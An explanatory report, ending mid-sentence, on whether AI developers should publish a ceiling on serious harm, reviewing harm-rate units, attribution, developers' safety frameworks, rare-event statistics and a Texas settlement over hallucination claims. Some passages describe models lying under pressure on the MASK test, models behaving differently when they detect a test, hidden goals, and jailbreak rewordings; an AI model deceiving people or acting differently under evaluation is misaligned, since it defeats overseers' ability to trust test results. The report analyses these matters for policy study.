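# Should AI developers publicly commit to an acceptable nonzero rate of serious harm?

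## What it means to commit to a rate of harm

When a product's maker commits to a rate of harm, it publicly states how much serious harm it will accept from the product, as a number above zero, and promises not to exceed it. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power have used numbers like this for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rarely do, although their most popular products have so many users, in the hundreds of millions, that some people will die or be gravely injured in ways that involve the product. People easily argue past one another about whether a developer should publish such a number, because one person may mean it as a prediction and another as permission.

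### Harm, exposure and risk

Serious harm here means death, grave injury or damage of comparable weight to a person. "Comparable weight" is vague, so each commitment needs its own list of the harms it counts. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is a starting point. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the term covers any incident or malfunction that leads to a death or to serious harm to someone's health, along with some kinds of damage to infrastructure, property, the environment and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, gives examples of serious harm to health, including a life-threatening illness, a condition that needs a hospital stay and a psychological disease that keeps a person from functioning day to day. For a chatbot, psychological harm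 could outweigh the rest. A developer that counts only deaths would publish a very different figure from one that also counts psychiatric crises, even if their products were identical.

The harm rate is the number of serious harms divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use over which someone counts them:

harm rate = serious harms ÷ exposure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that aviation measures risk per flight-hour and nuclear power per reactor-year. A chatbot has no natural unit like these, because a conversation can last anywhere from thirty seconds to months.

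Risk is broader than a harm rate because it combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The AI Act defines it this way, as does *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, publish for people who write technical standards. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the maker has put its safeguards in place, and ISO and IEC assume that every product has some.

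### The same rate in different units

Suppose a product has a billion weekly users and causes one serious harm for every 10 million user-weeks, where a user-week is one person using the product in one week. The product then causes 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 serious harms a week, or about 5,200 a year. Every row below describes this same situation. The conversation row also assumes that each user has 20 conversations a week.

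| Unit | Serious harms (invented product) |
|---|---|
| Per conversation | 1 in 200 million |
| Per user, per week | 1 in 10 million |
| Per user, per year | about 1 in 192,000 |
| Per user, over ten years | about 1 in 19,000 |
| All users, per day | about 14 |
| All users, per year | about 5,200 |

A press office would quote the top row of the table, and a plaintiff's lawyer would quote the bottom one. The weekly figure is also easy to mistake for a yearly one. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), published by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists everyday risks so that the public can compare them with the risks of reactors. It puts the chance of dying by lightning at 1 in 10 million a year. A chance of 1 in 10 million a *week* is 52 times as large. The invented product's yearly figure is about five times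 the risk HSE gave for dying in a gas fire or explosion at home, though HSE counted only deaths and the invented rate includes injuries.

An average over all users doesn't show who bears the risk. If all 5,200 harms fell on a vulnerable 1% of users, each of those 10 million people would face a risk of about 1 in 1,900 a year, and everyone else would face none.

The unit also matters when the product grows. If the user base doubles, a ceiling per user-week allows the developer to cause twice as many harms, whereas a ceiling on the yearly total would force it to halve its rate of harm per user. A ceiling per conversation becomes easier to meet when users start asking more short, harmless questions, even if nobody is any safer.

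### What existing thresholds cover

AI developers already publish limits, mostly on another kind of risk. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to deploy a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes these policies as addressing biological and other weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions. Many developers handle lesser risks under broader company policies.

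The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are limits defined by what a model can do. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where that skill could help someone build a biological weapon. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the residual risk is low enough to proceed. Capability thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, whereas a risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to check. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds for actual decisions.

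Almost none of this would cover the hypothetical product's 5,200 harms a year. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Thousands of separate incidents with one victim each would not meet that definition. Even for catastrophic risks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored almost every developer below 10% on defining a risk tolerance.

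### Which harms belong to the product

A harm rate needs a rule for which harms go into the numerator. If a chatbot gives a user the wrong dose of a heart drug and the user dies from taking it, the system caused the harm. If a user sinks into depression over months in which the chatbot echoes every dark thought, the system contributed, along with much else in the person's life. If a user mentions a plan for suicide and gets a cheerful answer about something unrelated, the system failed to prevent a harm that began elsewhere. If someone coaxes out dangerous instructions and uses them against a relative, the harm comes from misuse. The victim of misuse may never have used the product, so a rate per user would leave some of the people at risk out of its denominator.

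The European Commission's draft guidance would count much of this range. Under its but-for test, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The chain may be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and the doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The guidance also includes a case close to a failure to prevent harm, in which a system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and the doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. Misuse counts if it was reasonably foreseeable, but harm from users' unexpected errors does not.

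A but-for test requires a baseline for comparison, and developers can abuse that choice. The missed suicide plan counts as a product failure if the baseline is a chatbot that works as it should, but not if the baseline is no chatbot, since the person might well have died anyway. A developer that always uses the second baseline will report a lower rate of harm than one that compares its product with a working version. Koessler and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as one of several scope decisions behind any threshold; another is whether to count only first-order effects.

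Counting every harm in which the product was merely present would not work at this scale. HSE put the chance that a British man of 20 would die within a year at roughly 1 in 1,100. If the invented product's billion users died at that rate, about 17,500 would die each week from all causes, many after using the product that same day. The 100 serious harms it causes each week could not be distinguished from the rest without a way to estimate causes.

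### Five statements that share a number

Suppose the invented developer has settled all of this and publishes the figure "100 serious harms a week". It could be making any of five statements:

- a forecast: "We expect about 100 a week next year."
- a measured rate: "We found about 100 a week last year."
- a target: "We are working to bring the figure down to 100 a week."
- a ceiling: "If the figure goes above 100 a week, we will suspend the feature responsible."
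- a judgement of acceptability: "Up to 100 a week is a price worth paying for what the product does."

A published rate of harm can be a forecast, a measurement, a target, a ceiling or a judgement of what is acceptable, and each can fail in a different way. A developer whose forecast or measurement is wrong has not broken a promise. One that misses a target has fallen short of an ambition, while one that exceeds its own ceiling has an obligation to someone to act. A judgement that a rate is acceptable is a moral claim, so it can be mistaken even when every count of harm is accurate.

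A forecast, a target and a ceiling are largely independent. A developer could forecast 100 harms a week, aim for 50 and set its ceiling at 150. Setting a ceiling also does not by itself mean approving of the harms below it. A regulator that orders a recall at 100 injuries has not approved of the first 99. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on a meeting of experts at the AI Action Summit, describes thresholds as points above which further safeguards become necessary. Thresholds in this sense are ceilings. But the participants also saw thresholds as answers to the question "how safe is safe enough?", and warned that stating the answer as a probability can conceal the value judgement in it.

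A *stated tolerance* combines the ceiling with some form of the judgement. The developer says publicly that it will accept this much harm and will not exceed it. The ceiling binds the developer, but the judgement is probably what would shock people.

### Tolerable and acceptable

How shocking a commitment to a nonzero rate of harm should be depends on whether the harm is judged tolerable or acceptable. For Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to tolerate a risk is to live with it for some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, while still reducing it "if and as we can". An acceptable risk is one that people will take "pretty well as it is". HSE bases its regulation on this distinction. It refuses some risks whatever their benefit, and leaves others alone because they are so small that no further precaution is necessary. Risks in between must be "as low as reasonably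 practicable", a test that weighs the benefits of running the risk and the cost of reducing it further.

ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone which idea a company has in mind. Suppose the invented developer has a ceiling of 100 harms a week and gets down to 60. It can stop there if 100 was acceptable in HSE's sense, but if 100 was only tolerable, it must still make every further reduction that is reasonably practicable, and the ceiling is just the level above which no justification is accepted. The phrase "acceptable rate of harm" suggests the laxer reading, but the stricter one is a more defensible proposal, so this report uses it from here on.

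### The proposal and its rivals

Under the proposal, the developer of an AI product sets a ceiling above zero on the product's rate of serious harm. Before the period the ceiling covers, it publishes the ceiling, its definition of serious harm, how it attributes harm to the product, and the unit in which it measures exposure. It makes the commitment to the public, and to a regulator where there is one. It promises to keep reducing harm even when the rate is below the ceiling, and states in advance what it will do if the measured rate goes over. For example, a developer might promise that its assistant will cause or contribute to no more than one serious harm per 10 million user-weeks in the coming year. It might also promise that after any quarter above that rate, it will switch off the feature involved within two weeks and publish its investigation.

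The timing of the commitment matters because a developer with a launch date has a strong incentive to find its risks acceptable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets providers choose how much risk they will accept, but requires them to fix their criteria in advance so that they cannot loosen them when deciding whether to deploy. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, highlights this requirement. The consequences of crossing a threshold are less settled, and participants at the AI Action Summit left them open.

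Someone other than the developer could set the rate. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice, and the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for developers, holds that acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit call for wide public discussion. Whoever sets the rate must also decide whether to fix it or let it move with the rest of the industry. A limit fixed at one date may be hard to keep if competitors are laxer. A limit that moves can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each company adds a little risk compared with the others and the total rises.

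One of the two alternatives to the proposal is an implied zero-harm claim, which is safety language with no number in it. It lets the audience assume that the developer accepts no serious harm, even if the developer says nothing false. ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and they advise writers of standards to replace the word wherever possible. Yet, as Koessler and colleagues observe, a company that releases a product has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has said how much.

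The other alternative to a commitment is to publish only measured harm rates. Outsiders learn what happened and can draw their own conclusions, but the developer promises nothing about next year and owes no particular response if the rate doubles. Developers may like this option mainly because they never have to call any number of deaths tolerable.

British nuclear regulators faced a version of this choice in the 1980s. The size of industrial risks had been a matter for experts, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recalled that some of them thought the public would rather go on believing the risk was zero. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so in 1988. Its parent body, the Health and Safety Commission, asked the public for comments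 and published all of them later that year.

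## What AI developers now say about the harm they accept

No large AI developer seems to have published guidelines like HSE's for nuclear power. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, came closest. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical "risk acceptance criteria" that a system had to meet before deployment. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal test about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. xAI (2025) kept both numbers in a new framework published in December, but the one that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 has neither.

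### Why xAI's numbers were not rates of harm

Each number was a rate of model behaviour in a test. xAI developed the biology and chemistry test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and mixed restricted queries with harmless ones. The numerator is the number of restricted queries that the model answers and the denominator is the number it receives, so injured people appear nowhere in the fraction. Turning it into a rate of harm takes two more quantities:

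serious harms per year = dangerous requests per year × share answered × serious harms per answer

Suppose users sent Grok a million dangerous requests a year and it answered 1 in 20 of them, or 50,000. The criterion would allow five deaths a year if one answer in 10,000 led to a death that would not otherwise have happened, but only one death every thousand years if one answer in 50 million did. The framework contains no estimate of the number of dangerous requests or of how often an answer leads to a death, so an outsider can't tell which case is nearer the truth. xAI did say it was focusing on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it gave no probability for them.

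The share of queries answered on a fixed test may also be a poor guide to what a determined person can get. If every rewording of a question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 14 rewordings would have about a 51% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. xAI did not say whether its test included jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

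The dishonesty criterion is even less directly related to harm. xAI used it as its test for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer in a situation that pushes it to lie. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a would-be visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The assistant's answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answer. Critics objected that this measures how readily a model lies when instructed, which has little to do with whether it pursues goals of its own. A model with hidden goals would have good reason to look honest in a test, and xAI itself warned that models may behave differently when they recognise one. The critics also thought a limit of 1 in 2 was far too lax. Refusals and evasive answers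 don't count as lies, so a model can meet the limit while answering honestly less than half the time. Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied in 63% of cases and answered honestly in 14%.

The week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, and reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for it, above the framework's limit of 1 in 2. The company said the result raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The limit has no exception for coding models, but in the framework's last paragraph xAI allowed that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. That clause made the limit work more like a target. In December xAI kept both the limit and the clause.

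The June 2026 framework replaces the numbers with a procedure. xAI tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of each risk, adds a safety margin and reaches "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework mentions reviewing "risk tiers" but lists none, and it gives no reason for dropping the numbers. The old limits were so weak that removing them probably makes nobody less safe. But people outside the company can no longer check whether a model meets xAI's standard, as they could when Grok Code Fast 1 was subject to a limit of 1 in 2.

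### How other developers decide what is acceptable

Safety frameworks have used the word "acceptable" from the start. METR, the research group that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, describes their purpose in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as keeping risk at an acceptable level. Current frameworks differ mostly in how a company decides that risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's June document contain the same two consecutive sentences about accepting residual risk. Unlike xAI, OpenAI lists its tiers. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Tier 3 if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment" of test results and other evidence. It has sometimes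 assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

But these tiers are capability thresholds. OpenAI decides about harm afterwards, when it considers whether the residual risk is within "acceptable levels", which the framework does not define. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that exceeds those levels, and to record why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. If outsiders can read this record, they could learn more from it than from a number alone.

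Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, acknowledges more openly that its judgments of acceptable risk are loose. A model that reaches none of Google's capability thresholds automatically counts as acceptable. A model that reaches the threshold for misuse is acceptable if, among other things, Google judges that safeguards have brought the residual risk "to an acceptable level". This is circular unless something else defines the level, and Google offers only a list of considerations, such as how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is and how often related incidents have occurred. Google also reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if rival models are equally capable and have few safeguards. When several companies reason this way, they can produce the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described. Google acknowledges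 that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

The April 2026 version of Google's framework added "Tracked Capability Levels" for models that might cause significant but not severe harm. Google applies lighter versions of its procedures at these levels. It has not quantified "significant" or "severe". So far the levels cover only weapons and the risk that a model undermines human control.

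GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy matched each level of capability with safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It then explains whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. In the terms used earlier, this is a judgement of acceptability without a ceiling. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the justification is good enough. The board and an outside trust must also approve if the argument depends heavily on competitors' models being just as risky.

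Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy's web page that the Risk Reports would "quantify risk", but its headline ratings are in words. In one report, it rated the overall risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work as "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a change for the worse. But a reader can't tell from the words alone whether the risk went up by half or a hundredfold, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic considered it too high.

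### Scores for risk tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with the practices of older hazardous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The other nine companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, scored below 10%.

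Several companies scored reasonably well for describing in words what they want to prevent. Meta earned 75% on this criterion for listing "catastrophic outcomes" in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. But none of the twelve expressed a tolerance as a severity combined with a probability, and they scored almost nothing for seeking outside guidance on what the tolerance should be. Microsoft is fairly transparent but still leaves the tolerance out. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for explaining its governance structure, and it commits to publishing each model's risk classification, but it scored 13% on risk analysis and evaluation overall.

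The frameworks are not short of numbers, as the table shows, but the numbers measure other things.

| Number | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | xAI, 2025 | Behaviour in a test |
| Dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases | xAI, 2025 | Behaviour in a test |
| More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | xAI, August 2025 | Severity of an event |
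| More than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Severity of an event |
| Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, as Stelling and colleagues quote it | Severity of an event |
| AI progress at double its earlier pace | Anthropic, 2026 | Capability |

A company that calls 100 deaths catastrophic has said what harm it is worried about. To say how much risk it accepts, it would also have to say how likely such an event must be before the company would stop.

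Stelling and colleagues report that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, which is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table. They give a refusal rate above 99% as an example of what was missing. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 amounts to withholding an answer more than 95% of the time. That may be a bad threshold, but it is measurable, and Stelling and colleagues scored the framework that contained it.

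Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious benchmark. They scored what companies had written down rather than what they do, so a careful company with a terse document would score badly. Some of the scores are also out of date, because the study covered Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the rewrite, and an earlier version of Google's framework in which Google declined to set any acceptance criteria for misalignment.

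Companies might score low on risk tolerances because they prefer not to commit themselves, or because nobody knows how to set them. The study has some evidence for the second explanation. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would reach 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes tolerances. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet. That is a good explanation for engineered pandemics, which have no track record to count, but a weaker one for harms that already happen every week.

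### What the law requires

Neither of the main laws on safety frameworks has produced a stated tolerance for harm. The EU's AI Act puts obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice and giving the EU AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The framework must include acceptance criteria for systemic risk, but the provider sets them.

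Under its June framework, which follows the code's safety chapter, xAI applies its criteria to each systemic risk and to the total, with a safety margin, and proceeds only if it finds both acceptable. A company can do this without telling the public what its limit is.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion alone suggest. According to the text that xAI quotes in its December framework, the harm must also come from an incident in which the model does one of the following:

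- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

If 60 patients died because a chatbot gave a hospital the wrong drug dose, the deaths would exceed the law's casualty threshold but probably would not count as a catastrophe under the law. OpenAI mentions only "fatalities" in its own framework, while the law also counts serious injuries. This difference may not be meaningful, since OpenAI presents the figure as one example of the risks the framework covers.

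OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both the Californian law and the European code, and it contains no probability of harm, so the company apparently thinks neither requires one. The Californian law may even give developers a reason to leave numbers out. A company that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. It is much easier to prove that a company broke a limit of 1 in 2 than that its overall judgement was wrong. Any link between this incentive and xAI's decision to drop its numbers is speculation.

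### Harm to one person at a time

These documents all concern large-scale harm, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that a minority of frameworks also cover risks such as child sexual exploitation or large-scale discrimination. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms on the scale of existential threats, and deals with other concerns in its usage policy and its research on social effects. Of the headings in OpenAI's framework, "harmful manipulation" sounds closest to ordinary chatbot harm, but it refers to things like influence operations and election interference and would not cover a chatbot that deepens one user's depression.

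In October 2025, OpenAI released estimates, outside its framework, of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis. These figures are closer to everyday serious harm than anything in the frameworks, but they measure how common distress is among users, not how often ChatGPT causes harm.

The prevalence of distress can move in the opposite direction from harm. It could rise because a chatbot got better at helping people in crisis and more of them turned to it, or fall because the chatbot became so cold that they stopped confiding in it. To get a harm rate, OpenAI would have to find out what happened to these people and estimate what would have happened without the chatbot. It also set no tolerance alongside the figures, so no level of distress among users would oblige it to act.

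Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Some passages treat a reply as a policy that applies to everyone who might send the same message. Suppose 100,000 people ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Most might be worried parents, or people who have taken a second dose by mistake, while a few intend to hurt themselves. If the model cannot tell them apart, it has to choose one way of replying to all of them. A full answer could help someone hurt themselves, and a refusal could leave a parent without urgent information.

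A developer that trains its model to weigh replies this way can hardly claim to accept no harm, because even the best available policy will sometimes hurt someone. To estimate the total harm, though, the developer would also need to know how many such questions arrive each year and how often each kind of reply causes harm.

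## Measuring a harm rate and showing that it is met

A limit on serious harm is of little use if nobody can check whether the developer stayed within it. Checking is hard when the harm is rare, because estimating its rate takes a very large number of cases and much of the harm happens where the developer cannot see it.

### What a count of zero can show

Suppose reviewers check n cases and find no serious harm. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 100, for example, 100 cases in a row would be free of harm about 37% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence against that rate. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean run, set its chance at 5% and solve for p:

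(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The answer, 3/n, is the 95% upper confidence bound. If the true rate were any higher, the reviewers would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a harm. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it back to 1975 in the medical literature.

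When a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is often much higher than people expect. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-written hospital summaries and judged none likely to cause severe harm or death. By the rule of three, up to 3% of such summaries could still be that dangerous. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no case of a certain kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. That result is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 930.

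To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers need 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 cases with no failure. This assumes that they notice every failure. If they catch only 80% of failures, they need 300,000 ÷ 0.8 = 375,000 cases in which they find none.

Honest developers would also often fail this test. A product whose true rate is half the limit would complete 300,000 cases without a failure only about 22% of the time, and even one at a tenth of the limit would pass only 74% of the time. To be confident of passing, a developer needs either a product far safer than it promised or a larger sample that allows a few failures.

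### When reviewers find a few failures

If the limit is 1 failure in 100,000 cases, a developer that observes one failure in 300,000 has a rate of only a third of the limit, which doesn't show a breach. But that failure raises the upper confidence bound on the rate to about 1 in 63,000, so the developer can no longer show that it met the limit. Each further failure increases the number of cases needed to show compliance.

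| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 1.05 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | about 1.7 million |

*CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many trial runs it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time: 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. The developer has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it can add runs after every failure until the result looks good, it gets many chances to pass, and the true confidence is lower than stated.

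A stated tolerance should therefore specify whether the observed rate or its upper confidence bound has to stay below the ceiling. If only the observed rate counts, a developer can pass by checking very few cases. Using the upper bound requires the developer to collect enough evidence to demonstrate safety, because the bound stays high when few cases have been checked.

For a very popular product, the main obstacle can be finding the harms rather than sample size. The invented chatbot from the first section, with its billion weekly users, causes about 1,300 serious harms a quarter. If the developer could find them all, chance would usually move the total by no more than about 5%.

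### Harms away from the screen

A reviewer can check a hospital summary against the patient's chart, but a chatbot's log won't show that a user closed the app and took a fatal overdose that night. The developer may learn of the death from a relative, a lawyer or a journalist, or may never learn of it.

Counting the reports of harm that a developer receives is a poor way to measure its harm rate. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report that they had no burglary with one where only 10% do. Neither result proves that there were no burglaries, but the first is much better evidence that they are rare. A developer that receives four reports of serious harm a week might be causing five harms or five hundred. The number of reports could also triple after a newspaper story while the number of harms stayed the same. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating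 safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance on drug safety advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

The developer could instead follow a random sample of users, with their permission, and find out what happened to them. To show a rate below 1 in 10 million user-weeks, it would need 30 million user-weeks without a serious harm, or about 577,000 people followed for a year. A survey alone wouldn't be enough, because the people who were harmed most are the least likely to answer. The study would need hospital and death records, and most people would hesitate to let a chatbot company link those to their conversations.

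### Harms that would have happened anyway

Even with complete records, the developer could not tell which harms it had caused. If the invented chatbot's 5,200 yearly harms were all deaths, they would add less than 0.6% to the deaths expected anyway among its billion users, at the HSE rate used earlier. Over a full year, that increase is too large to be chance, but researchers would need a comparison group almost identical to the users to detect it. If users were 1% less likely to die than non-users because they were richer, the chatbot would appear to save lives.

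Looking at one cause of death, such as suicide, lowers the background rate and makes the effect easier to see, but it still doesn't identify individual victims. If heavy users attempted suicide 20% more often than otherwise similar people, about one in six of their attempts (0.2 ÷ 1.2) would be above the normal number, and nobody could tell which ones.

A developer can get a fairer comparison by first giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users. Any difference in harm between the halves would then come from the safeguard or from chance. However, this would measure the effect of the safeguard, not of the chatbot as a whole.

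Even with better statistics, comparing users with non-users measures only the product's net effect. A chatbot that caused 100 deaths a week and prevented 150 would lower the death rate among its users, but its developer could still be violating a ceiling on the deaths it causes. Counting those deaths requires reviewing cases one by one. For instance, a panel could read the conversations and apply the but-for test from the European Commission's draft guidance. Panels will often be unsure, so the developer has to specify in advance whether the ceiling covers deaths the chatbot "possibly caused" or only those it "probably caused".

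### A product that keeps changing

The rule of three assumes that all n cases come from the same system, used in the same way. Engineers can test the same valve design for years, but AI developers replace their models often, so 300,000 clean cases from the old model are only indirect evidence about the new one. Partly for this reason, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, consider standard failure-rate calculations insufficient for AI. For novel or very rare events, they recommend estimating likelihood in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. These bands reflect the uncertainty, but they would make a ceiling hard to enforce. If the true rate could be anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, nobody can tell whether a developer has exceeded a limit of 1 in 5 million.

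The way people use a model also changes, and small changes can greatly affect the harm rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a query, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Tests before release can also miss failures because they sample far fewer answers than the model gives in real use. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. A test with one answer per request would therefore have missed most of the requests that could produce a harmful answer.

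Models may also behave better when they detect a test, as xAI warned in its framework. Measuring the model's behaviour in ordinary use avoids this problem, but by then the people in the sample have already been exposed to the risk.

### Definitions that lower the count

A developer can considerably reduce its reported rate by narrowing what it counts, without changing the product. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions of failure on the same outputs. The strict definition counts only harmful outputs, the medium adds answers that the model should have refused to give, and the broad adds gibberish. Google's Gemma failed to refuse in about 14% of cases but produced almost no gibberish, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in about 6%. The strict definition excludes both problems.

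Words like "severe" are just as open to interpretation, and one of the few AI companies to advertise a very low failure rate used that word.

### Pieces Technologies and "<1 per 100,000"

Pieces Technologies is a Texas company whose AI summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for doctors and nurses. In an August 2023 press release, the company announced that the system had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It used "hallucinations" to mean incorrect or misleading statements by the AI. The company guaranteed its low rate by contract, and its chief executive expected to get below one severe error per million summaries. For comparison, the company cited studies in which as many as 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors.

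Pieces later advertised a rate a hundred times lower than its 2023 figure. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) quotes the claims as "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000", which are the same number. The product may have improved that much. But the 2023 release also gave the rate as "<.001", without a percent sign, so a customer who saw both versions would have needed to know how the rate was calculated to tell whether the product had improved or the percent sign was a mistake.

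On 18 September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. His office (Texas Attorney General, 2024) alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The office considered the claims a violation of Texas's deceptive trade practices law, but did not estimate the true rate in its announcement.

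Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the agreement never mentioned the safety of its products and that the press release misrepresented what it had signed. In its defence, it also pointed out that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk. That is also a reason to doubt the figure's value to a hospital, since a severe hallucination rate of "fewer than 1 per 100,000" means little without a definition of "severe".

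The settlement imposed no fine. Pieces agreed to the following terms for five years, although the attorney general's office can end them after one:

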